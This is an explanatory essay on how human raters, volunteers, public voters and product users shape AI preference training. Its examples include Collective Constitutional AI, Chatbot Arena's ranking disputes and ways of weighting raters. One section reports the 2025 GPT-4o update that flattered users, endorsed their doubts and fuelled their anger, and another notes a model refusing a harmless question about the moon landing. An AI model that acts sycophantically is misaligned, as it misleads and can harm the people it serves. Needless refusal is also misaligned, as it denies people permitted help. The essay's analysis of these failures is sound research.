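To measure what this does for training, they took the prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the rater and always chose the answer closer to one particular value. They trained Llama models on its choices, and GPT-4o then judged whether the trained model or the original better expressed that value. A win rate of 50% means that training achieved nothing. These are the results for the larger Llama model, trained with direct preference optimization:

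| Value the rater favoured | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

Using 21 models instead of one to get variety hardly helped. With the new sampling, win rates were mostly between 70% and 90% across all fine-tuning methods, with a few much lower.

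The experiment isolates the effect of the options well, because the same artificial rater chose in every condition. It doesn't show how well models would learn from real people, who are less consistent than GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues also say they would ideally have tested more kinds of preference than these two scales.

They then used the method to build the dataset. Through a data-labelling vendor, they hired 3,603 raters in the same five countries and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Raters had no rubric and had to follow their own opinion, ignoring what the company or anyone else might value. They completed a median of 26 conversations each, though some did many more, and the most active rater completed 249. Each conversation yielded at most four comparisons, so that person supplied at most about 0.4% of the 233,319 comparisons. In Anthropic's 2022 project,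 the 20 most prolific raters supplied an average of about ten times that share each.

Votes in Community Alignment are spread widely, but the researchers, the vendor and a Llama model still determined much of what raters judged and how. The Llama model wrote the candidate answers, so its interpretation of "diverse values" determined what raters could choose. It also drafted the 1,146 fixed prompts, under instructions to avoid politics, physical health, human rights and several other subjects, though raters could raise these in conversations they started themselves. The task instructions and the explanations raters had to write were in English, which excluded people in Brazil or India who don't know the language. The instruction to "use your own opinion" also sets a standard of judgment, because it discourages raters from asking which answer would be better for other people.

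### From many labellers to a few drafters

Somebody has to write the rubric that sets the standard of judgment. In AI development, a constitution is a more general written standard, a list of principles for a model's behaviour. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model uses a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful" to choose between two answers. The project then trains on the model's choices instead of human labels of which answer is less harmful.

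People who write instructions and rubrics may supply none of the labels and still affect every score. Suppose a rubric for replies to customer complaints has eight criteria about accuracy and two about tone, and an answer's score is the share of criteria it meets. Tone then makes up 20% of the score. If the rubric's author splits the two tone criteria into six narrower ones, tone makes up 6 of 14 criteria, or 43%, though nobody decided that it should matter more. A thousand careful graders would all reproduce that weighting. Their near-perfect agreement would show that the rubric is clear, but not that they agree with its weighting.

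The experts who draft rubrics share influence with the AI labs that order the rubrics, because the labs can decide which tasks get one. According to 凤凰网, labs sometimes want rubrics only for tasks that their models still fail, so the experts first have to invent requests that the model can't handle. A banker may then decide what a good financial analysis contains, but only for those requests.

The developer's general objectives are a level above the instructions and options. Chalkidis found that all the developers in the survey defined these objectives as some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but it was often unclear who had chosen them. The documents also rarely explained which objective should take priority when they conflict. For a question like how to dose a dangerous medicine at home, that ranking probably matters more than the list of objectives.

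### Public input on the drafting

In 2023, researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried letting members of the public write a constitution. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because such participants had given poor data in a pilot.

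Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before proposing one. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way to do it.

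They didn't simply keep the most popular statements. Software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement $s$ got a score called group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 1}, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 2}, s).$$

Suppose group 1 is twice as large as group 2. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. One with 99% support in group 1 and 60% in group 2 also has 86% support overall, but scores 0.59. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the statement with even support would have qualified.

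*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring rule partly meets this objection, since it protects a minority large and distinctive enough to form one of the groups, but not one spread across both. If a tenth of each group objects to a statement and everyone else agrees with it, the statement scores 0.81 and passes.

The researchers made many of the remaining choices by hand. They set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's. They merged similar statements so that an idea wouldn't gain weight through repetition, although Anthropic's text used the word "harmless" six times. They then reworded the statements as instructions to a model. The finished text shared about half its concepts with Anthropic's, but put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

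Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, while the other refused to answer. These results are good evidence that changing the constitution changed the model, but weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because the researchers had no direct measure of how closely it followed the principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that this still needed investigation.

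The comparison also kept a large part of the training fixed. Both models learned from the same human labels on helpfulness and the same set of harmful prompts, and the public had chosen neither. Anthropic still decided what went into Claude, its commercial model.

OpenAI ran a larger exercise on its Model Spec, a long public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. For *Collective alignment* (2025), more than 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to sensitive requests. About a third lived in the US, and all could read English.

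These participants didn't draft or read the Spec. OpenAI selected the prompts and generated four answers to each, three of them meant to reflect different realistic opinions. Participants ranked the answers, gave reasons, scored ready-made rubrics and wrote rubric items of their own. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

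The 80% figure measures support for the Spec only loosely. If it counts pairs of answers, choosing at random would have given 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had also learned from data on human preferences, so it may have agreed with people partly for that reason. Four answers can reveal a disagreement only if at least one of them expresses it.

OpenAI used both a researcher and an automated system to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. It then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, planned products and risks that participants couldn't have seen. It didn't check the final proposals with the participants. It adopted some and set others aside. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience. OpenAI refused to allow political content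 tailored to particular people or groups, despite substantial support among participants, because of the risk of individual political targeting on a large scale. It put off a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for the refusal, because someone who ranks four replies to one request has no reason to think about what happens when a campaign sends ten million such requests. But the refusal meant that participants had only an advisory role in the company's decision.

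No comparable exercise with published results seems to have followed in 2026. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in collective alignment and similar ways of gathering public feedback.

### Are written standards easier to challenge?

Defenders of written standards can reply that somebody always sets the agenda and that it is better to do so in public. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that people can understand and debate a constitution far more easily than "opaque choices by crowdworkers". OpenAI similarly argues that its Model Spec gives outsiders a reference point for criticising the company's approach.

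This seems right, though incomplete. Anthropic's 2022 raters mostly used their own idea of what was helpful, and nobody can point to a written instruction that made them reward dead links. If a rubric criterion favoured answers with many links, a critic could quote it and the author could change it.

The argument works only for texts that people can read. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) listed no detailed specification for the models of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. A public specification is also a separate document from the instructions raters receive. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec but scored zero in Stanford's 2025 transparency index on disclosing the instructions it gave to the people who created its data. The rubrics that experts write through Mercor are confidential.

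Even a public text leaves room for interpretation. Under the Model Spec, a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. OpenAI concedes that this line can be read in many ways. Different readings would rank the same answers differently, so whoever picks the reading has influence that isn't visible in the text. A model may also fail to follow its specification, however it is read. *SpecEval* (2025) treats it as an open question whether anyone can measure how well models follow their specifications effectively and efficiently.

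Developers could also make labels easier to criticise by publishing them with the raters' reasons. The Community Alignment dataset is public, and raters gave written reasons for 44% of its comparisons. A critic would still have to argue with thousands of separate choices instead of one sentence. But making something easier to criticise doesn't give critics any power over the developer. Many of OpenAI's participants disagreed with its limits on tailored political content, and the company kept those limits.

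## Volunteers, public voting and product users

Some projects use open participation, where anyone who meets a few basic conditions, such as creating an account, can contribute. Influence can still be unequal, because a few people may supply most of the labels. The organisers can shift influence further when they decide which contributions to use and how to weight them.

### OpenAssistant's volunteers

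In 2023, most large collections of human feedback belonged to companies that kept them private. OpenAssistant tried to build a public one with volunteers. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 people took part. The dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 ratings of message quality. People submitted all but 8,576 of the messages.

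The organisers divided the work into single steps, so a volunteer who left after five minutes had still finished something useful. A step might be writing an opening prompt, answering it as the assistant, continuing the conversation as the user, labelling a message, or ranking several answers to the same prompt. A prompt could receive several answers, and each answer several follow-ups, so conversations branched like trees. Any path from the opening prompt to a later message reads as one conversation, though a different person may have written each message.

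Volunteers wrote so many prompts that the organisers held a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 trees in the dataset, 52,159 (78%) were single prompts still waiting in the lottery. Only 10,968 trees, about one in six, were complete, and Kilcher and colleagues recommend using these for most training. Most prompts therefore had no effect on a model trained on the recommended data.

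Volunteers earned points instead of money, and the points counted towards daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Answering as the assistant earned more points than writing a prompt because it took more work. Many of the points for an answer came later, if other volunteers ranked it highly, and its author could lose points if others voted it down or marked it as spam. This scoring encourages good answers, but it also gives people a reason to write whatever the regular volunteers like.

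When several volunteers flagged a message as spam, the system removed it automatically. Moderators reviewed other complaints, using a "Trollboard" that listed the contributors with the most reports, down-votes and negative labels. They could delete a single message or everything a person had written, and deleting a message also removed every reply beneath it. In a sample of 74,781 messages, volunteers and moderators had removed 4.6%. Software that detects toxic language scored the removed messages higher on average than the rest, but still low. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that factual errors and poor grammar explain some of the other deletions.

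They also found that a small number of "power users" had contributed a significant proportion of the dataset, and they expect it to over-represent those people's values and interests. They didn't measure these users' leave-out influence (how different the trained models would have been without them). The project combined several people's rankings of the same answers using a voting rule based on head-to-head majorities. Everyone who ranks a set of answers has an equal say about that set, but a prolific volunteer has a say about many more sets.

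English and Spanish messages dominate the dataset. The project grew out of an English-speaking community of open-source programmers, and well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning then publicised it. Although anyone could join, the makeup of the rater pool therefore depended heavily on a few people with large audiences.

Only 270 people, about 2% of the volunteers, answered the project's demographic survey. Of these, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Kilcher and colleagues apply these figures to the annotators in general, but they advertised the survey on the project's Discord chat server and acknowledge that active contributors were more likely to reply. Most of the volunteers were probably young men, but the figures for the whole group could be quite different.

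The volunteers' writing may have influenced the final models more than their rankings did. Models trained only to imitate the written answers beat the RLHF versions on some tests and lost on others. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this is partly because their reward models learned from rankings of human-written answers, whereas OpenAI's InstructGPT project had people rank a model's own answers.

### Anonymous voting in Chatbot Arena

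Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote, began in 2023 as an academic project. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names are revealed count towards the ranking, which stops people from voting for a company they like.

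The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, counting a tie as a win and a loss for each model, and shows the scores on a scale like chess's Elo ratings. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. People write their own prompts and can vote as often as they like, so frequent voters have more influence over both the questions and the verdicts.

An open site can attract an unusual group of users. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) say that Arena's users lean towards software developers. One released sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The mix of users also changes over time. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian could rise in the rankings without improving.

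### Who gains from Arena's votes?

Singh and colleagues examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI developer with its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They mainly objected to private testing, in which Arena let developers enter unreleased versions of a model under codenames, see the scores, and publish only the score of the version they released. In March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models, the researchers found 27 private Meta versions on the site.

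Private testing can raise a published score through luck. If a developer enters 27 identical copies of one model, and chance typically moves each score by 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the two scores were within the normal margin of error. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the better score benefits from this kind of error. Arena's stronger argument is that new votes after a model's release reduce the advantage gained by luck. It calculates that choosing the best of 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the effect then shrinks towards zero. A model with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6% of the time.

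Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains. Arena objected that these gains depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile, since it reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

Developers also test versions that really differ, and new votes won't remove the advantage of choosing the one voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best model. But the best model for Arena's voters may not be best for everyone else. Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to human voters, which differed from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by independent software developer and blogger Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also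 added the public version to the site.

The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was open to everyone. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. Arena says it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could test privately, and that large labs enter more models because they build more. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply didn't address developers testing many versions and publishing only the best score.

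### The data that voters supply

Arena's voters also supply material that developers can train on. A developer that runs its own model for the site receives every prompt sent to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated each company's share of the data from the number of contests its models took part in. They put Google's share at 19.2% and OpenAI's at 20.4%, compared with a combined 29.7% for 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the highest daily figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

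Arena objected that open models had received 40.9% of the data, not the 8.8% that the researchers reported for open-source models. Much of the dispute comes from whether "open" includes open-weight models. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, which add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

To measure how much Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on equal amounts of data, varying the share that came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o to judge their answers against those of a small Llama model.

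| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against the Llama model on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge didn't improve. Arena fairly pointed out that an AI judged this test and that the prompts were fixed, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with real voters. However, 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts that Singh and colleagues examined from the live site appeared again word for word in January 2025, so a developer with one month's prompts knows some of the next month's prompts in advance.

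### How Arena's rules have changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena has adopted one fully and another in part, judging by its policy as last updated in April (Arena, 2026).

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Only the developer sees the scores of unreleased versions |
| Limit the number of private versions | Any developer can test several, if Arena has the capacity |
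| Retire the same share of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Choose contests that reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but new and leading ones may appear more |
| List every retired model | A public list records them |

According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena also began marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" in September 2025, until enough new votes arrive after release. That addresses the luck in private testing, but not the advantage of choosing among versions that really differ. In July 2025, Arena had tightened its limits on votes from very common prompts, and these limits remove about 10% of all votes. That month it also improved its method of giving less weight to common types of contest.

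This reweighting stops frequently shown models from dominating the calculation, but it doesn't stop frequent voters from doing so. Arena removes votes from people with statistically unusual patterns, on the grounds that their choices are arbitrary, but this could also remove sincere votes from people with unusual tastes. Researchers have also shown that a small number of voters can manipulate an open leaderboard.

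### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change an Arena ranking. In a historical dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4.

Testing every possible pair of votes would have taken far too long, so the researchers estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most, and fitted the scores again. The second fit confirmed that the two models swap places, though the method can miss other small sets of votes that would also change the ranking. The method applies leave-out influence to single votes instead of raters.

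Both votes were surprising defeats for the second-ranked GPT-4 version, which lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. A newer AI model judged that a typical user wouldn't have made either choice. Surprising votes have the most influence in a Bradley–Terry fit. If the scores give a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win pulls it up.

The result mostly shows that the two models were almost tied, not that two people controlled the ranking. Suppose models A and B each face the same opponents 5,000 times, and A wins 3,501 contests while B wins 3,500. Removing two of B's losses is enough to put B ahead. If A had won 3,600, putting B ahead would require removing 139 of its losses. Chance typically moves the difference between two such win rates by about 0.9 percentage points, so a lead of 0.02 points is no evidence that A is better, while a lead of 2 points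 is probably real.

The swap also did little harm in itself, since either GPT-4 version would have served users about equally well. It matters if journalists, investors or developers treat first place as a meaningful victory. The researchers also searched for the most damaging pair of votes to remove, and removing two at random would almost never have caused the swap.

Other rankings took more votes to change:

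| Ranking | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena, for questions about images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena, for models that search the web | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, with expert judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang, Shen and colleagues think MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. It also compared only six models, which may have been further apart in quality. But near-ties may not explain everything, because in some arenas one model was alone in first place even after allowing for the margin of error, and removing a small share of the votes still moved it out of first place. The researchers recommend asking voters how confident they are and using prompts that separate good models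 from very good ones.

### Product users and who answers them

A company with a popular chatbot can collect feedback without asking anyone to visit a special site. Users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. ChatGPT also occasionally shows people two answers and asks which one they prefer. The company decides who sees such a comparison, but users decide whether to judge it carefully, click at random or ignore it. Users also choose when to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

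Users who click feedback buttons may differ from those who don't. Suppose a chatbot corrects a common mistake for 10,000 users, satisfying 8,000 and annoying 2,000. If 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 8% of the annoyed users click thumbs-down, the company receives 80 positive and 160 negative votes for an answer that four out of five people liked. Adding more users wouldn't change this ratio if they reacted and clicked at the same rates.

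The way a product asks for feedback can introduce bias too. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chats into contests between two random models. The prompts in these contests were longer and harder than those from people who had come to vote, and more of them involved programming. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if one from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now corrects for both effects when it calculates scores.

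People can also influence a ranking without voting. Agent Arena, a leaderboard that Arena launched in June 2026, uses behaviour such as downloading a file or retrying a request. The ranking therefore includes people who never click a feedback button, but the company has to interpret what they do. Someone who retries, for example, may dislike the first answer, or may like it and want another.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

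On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. The company trains models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had said that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

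The developer decides how much thumbs ratings count toward the total reward, even when millions of people supply them. Changing that weight can make a flattering answer outscore a frank one even if no user's opinion changes. Suppose the frank answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0 on thumbs, while the flattering one scores 0.4 and 1. If thumbs make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer wins by 0.80 to 0.52. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.50.

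Before the release, OpenAI ran a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. The company's standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision. The trial measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to earn them would naturally do well.

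Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. The first three changes shift some influence from users to OpenAI's staff. That seems reasonable here, since the staff noticed something that didn't show up in the click data, but they could also use that influence to overrule users who were right.

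This case is good evidence that user feedback can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence that the thumbs signal caused the problem. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how it used fresher data and the model's memory of past chats, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish a test with only the thumbs signal removed.

### Do raters prefer agreeable answers?

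If people generally reward agreement, any method that learns from their choices could make a model sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using three datasets of preference comparisons: Anthropic's 2022 data, Chatbot Arena's votes and Community Alignment. An AI grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it, and the researchers checked how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one.

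| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap when a moral or interpersonal claim was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Ties were the most common result everywhere, and the overall preference for agreement was small. Some of that preference was appropriate, because a good answer should agree with a user who is right. But Arena's voters favoured agreement much more strongly when someone made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships, where flattery could do real harm.

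This may be because Arena's voters judge replies to their own questions, and few people like being told that they treated a friend badly. Anthropic's raters had to choose as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment was designed to collect diverse values. But the datasets also differ in other ways. Arena usually compares two different models, while Community Alignment's answers all came from one model, so they may have offered less choice between agreeing and disagreeing. The researchers work at Meta, which created Community Alignment.

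Training can magnify a small preference into a large one. Excluding ties, Arena's voters chose the more agreeable answer by odds of 1.43 to 1. If a model were equally likely to give two answers that differed only in agreeableness, ideal training under the earlier formula with a weak penalty ($\tau = 0.1$) would make it give the more agreeable one about 37 times as often as the other. The study didn't include ChatGPT's thumbs data, so it doesn't measure how strongly users preferred agreement in the GPT-4o case.

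### Filtering careless users

Product users know what they wanted from an answer, which a hired rater often has to guess. But they have no obligation to judge carefully, and a company can't easily check them with gold questions or repeat items because users choose their own prompts. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a check that works without controlling the prompts. The company shows answers from two models, one known to be stronger, and counts how often each user prefers the stronger model's answer.

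As in the self-consistency model described earlier, a user judges carefully a fraction $\eta$ of the time and otherwise picks at random. If careful people prefer the stronger model with probability $\mu$, then

$$P(\text{picks the stronger model}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

With $\mu = 0.74$, a fully attentive user should choose the stronger model in 37 of 50 comparisons on average, and someone who is attentive 20% of the time should choose it in about 27. The method estimates how attentiveness varies across users, then uses each person's choices to estimate how attentive that person is. The company can then discard labels from the least attentive people.

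Cai and Li tested this with 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. A reward model supplied the careful choices, and the rest were random. They then trained a language model on the choices. Keeping only the most attentive 80% of users raised the trained model's win rate against the original model from 60% to 64% when $\mu$ was 0.74. When both answers came from the same model, $\mu$ was 0.5 and filtering made no difference, because careful and careless users looked alike.

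The simulation leaves out sincere differences of taste, since the same reward model made every careful choice. Suppose a real user reads everything but likes short answers, which the weaker model often gives, and so picks each model half the time. The formula would estimate this person's attentiveness as zero, the same as for someone who clicks at random. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when their prompts differ and estimating $\mu$ separately for each group. That would help this user only if the company also grouped people by taste.

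## Ways to spread influence across raters

A developer can change how much each rater counts by capping the number of labels each person contributes, reweighting those labels, or having more people judge each item. It can also change the rule for aggregating labels, which affects raters' influence even when everyone supplies the same number. Discarding careless raters changes who is in the pool, but not how much each remaining rater counts.

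### Caps and weights

In the earlier pool of 100 raters, ten people who prefer answer A gave 900 labels each and 90 who prefer B gave 50 each. A cap of 100 labels per rater cuts the first group's total from 9,000 to 1,000 and leaves the second group's 4,500 unchanged. A's share falls from 67% to 18%, and the effective number of raters rises from about 22 to 93. But the developer now uses only 5,500 of its 13,500 labels.

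Alternatively, the developer can keep every label and divide its weight by the number of labels its rater gave. If rater $i$ gave $n_i$ labels, the fit maximizes

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \ln p_{ij},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the predicted chance of the choice that rater $i$ made in comparison $j$. Everyone's labels then add up to one vote.

| | Labels used | A's share | Effective number of raters |
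|---|---|---|---|
| Every label counts equally | 13,500 | 67% | 22 |
| Cap of 100 per rater | 5,500 | 18% | 93 |
| Cap of 50 per rater | 5,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Each label weighted by $1/n_i$ | 13,500 | 10% | 100 |

Weighting keeps every label, but 9,000 of them now count for very little. The formula for the effective number of raters can measure this loss if each label's share of the total weight replaces each rater's share of the labels. By that measure, the weighted labels are as precise as about 5,500 equally weighted ones, almost exactly the number that the cap of 100 leaves.

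A developer that announces the cap in advance doesn't pay for labels it won't use, but it needs more raters. Collecting 13,500 labels at no more than 100 each takes at least 135 raters, and the developer has to find, test and train them all. Weighting can also overcorrect, since someone who makes one hasty comparison gets the same total weight as someone who carefully makes 900. Dividing by the square root of $n_i$ is a compromise, and in this example it gives A 32%.

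Both remedies reduce bias, the systematic error from counting some people too much, but increase variance, the chance error that shrinks as labels accumulate. With thousands of labels on one question, the reduction in bias is well worth the added variance. If everyone were equally unsure and picked A 60% of the time, cutting 13,500 labels to 5,500 would raise the typical chance error only from 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. When people are firmly divided, as in the example, the cap removes nearly 50 points of bias.

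The cap is harder to justify when the labels are spread thinly over many subjects. If a subject has ten labels and the cap keeps four, the typical chance error rises from about 15 points to 24. Bias and chance error combine as the sum of their squares, so even a cap that removed all the bias would improve the estimate only if the prolific raters had been skewing it by more than about 19 points.

No published experiment seems to have compared reward models trained with and without a cap. Ghafouri and colleagues did test weighting by rater on one small set of real data, the 44 cases in which PRISM participants gave the same reply very different scores. They averaged each person's score differences first and then averaged across people, so that nobody with several cases could dominate. The average for each category of inconsistency changed by less than one point, while the overall average fell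 from 34.96 to 33.17.

This is weak evidence that weighting is unnecessary. PRISM gave everyone a similar number of conversations, so influence was already spread fairly evenly, and the researchers didn't train a reward model on the reweighted data. Weighting could change the results much more in a pool where 20 people supply 80% of the labels.

Equal votes are also not the right aim for every question. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) discusses anonymity, the democratic condition that it must not matter who cast which ballot, and notes that a developer may have reasons to break it, such as some raters' greater experience. Weighting raters by accuracy suits checkable questions but not contested ones. If raters judge a factual item independently, the most accurate weighted vote gives someone who is right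 with probability $p$ a weight of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A rater who is right 90% of the time then counts 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time.

### Matching groups to the population

If group $g$ makes up a share $P_g$ of the population but supplies a share $s_g$ of the labels, the developer can give each of its labels the weight

$$w_g = \frac{P_g}{s_g}.$$

In the earlier online crowd, this gives rural raters a weight of 4 and city raters about 0.84. The unequal weights make the crowd only as precise as an unweighted one about 68% as large. That loss wouldn't be noticeable with 100,000 raters, but in a crowd of 200, ten rural people would carry a fifth of the total weight, and one odd opinion among them could visibly change the result.

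Group weights don't reduce concentration within a group, and they can increase its effect. If one rater supplied most of the rural labels, giving those labels a weight of 4 quadruples that person's influence. A developer that uses both kinds of weight should therefore equalize raters within each group before weighting the groups.

Recruiting the right mix of raters from the start avoids extreme weights. Zhang and colleagues did this for Community Alignment, balancing parts of the dataset by age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries. Conitzer and colleagues suggest training a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, then combining the predicted ratings of a simulated representative population. This would let developers correct the mix after collection, but it depends on those characteristics predicting people's judgments. Raj found that demographics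 explained little of the variation in how generously PRISM participants scored, which is a reason to check this first.

### Several raters on the same item

In an overlap design, several people judge the same answers to the same prompt. A prolific rater then gets only one vote on each item, and the developer can see how much people disagree. However, 10,000 labels cover only 1,000 items with ten raters each, compared with 10,000 items with one rater each, so the developer trains the reward model on far fewer prompts.

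Conitzer and colleagues propose giving each set of answers to a jury, whose members each rank the answers. Before training the reward model, the developer combines the rankings using an explicitly chosen voting rule. But a small jury may not reflect the majority view. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a random jury of nine has a majority for A only 73% of the time.

Keeping every rater's label preserves the size of the split. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many prominent projects instead replace the labels with the majority's choice before fitting a model, which makes a 5–4 vote look the same as a 9–0 vote. This also changes the voting rule from counting how often an answer wins to counting how many other answers it beats by a majority, which is known as the Copeland rule.

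Community Alignment's overlapping labels make it possible to compare such rules on real judgments.

### What pooled fitting does with hidden groups

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's income, religion or interpretation of the instructions.

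They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit deals with hidden context by applying an old voting rule, the Borda count. An answer's Borda count can be written as its average chance of beating the others. With $m$ answers,

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ beats } b).$$

Fitting the model raises an answer's score when the recorded labels show more wins than the model predicts, and lowers it when they show fewer. It stops when the two match, so the answers with the most wins end up with the highest scores. The proof assumes that the project compares every pair equally often and that the model can give each answer any score.

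Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to US colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Suppose the two groups would rate their satisfaction like this:

| | Share of users | Answer mentions the grant | Answer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income students | 80% | 8 | 9 |
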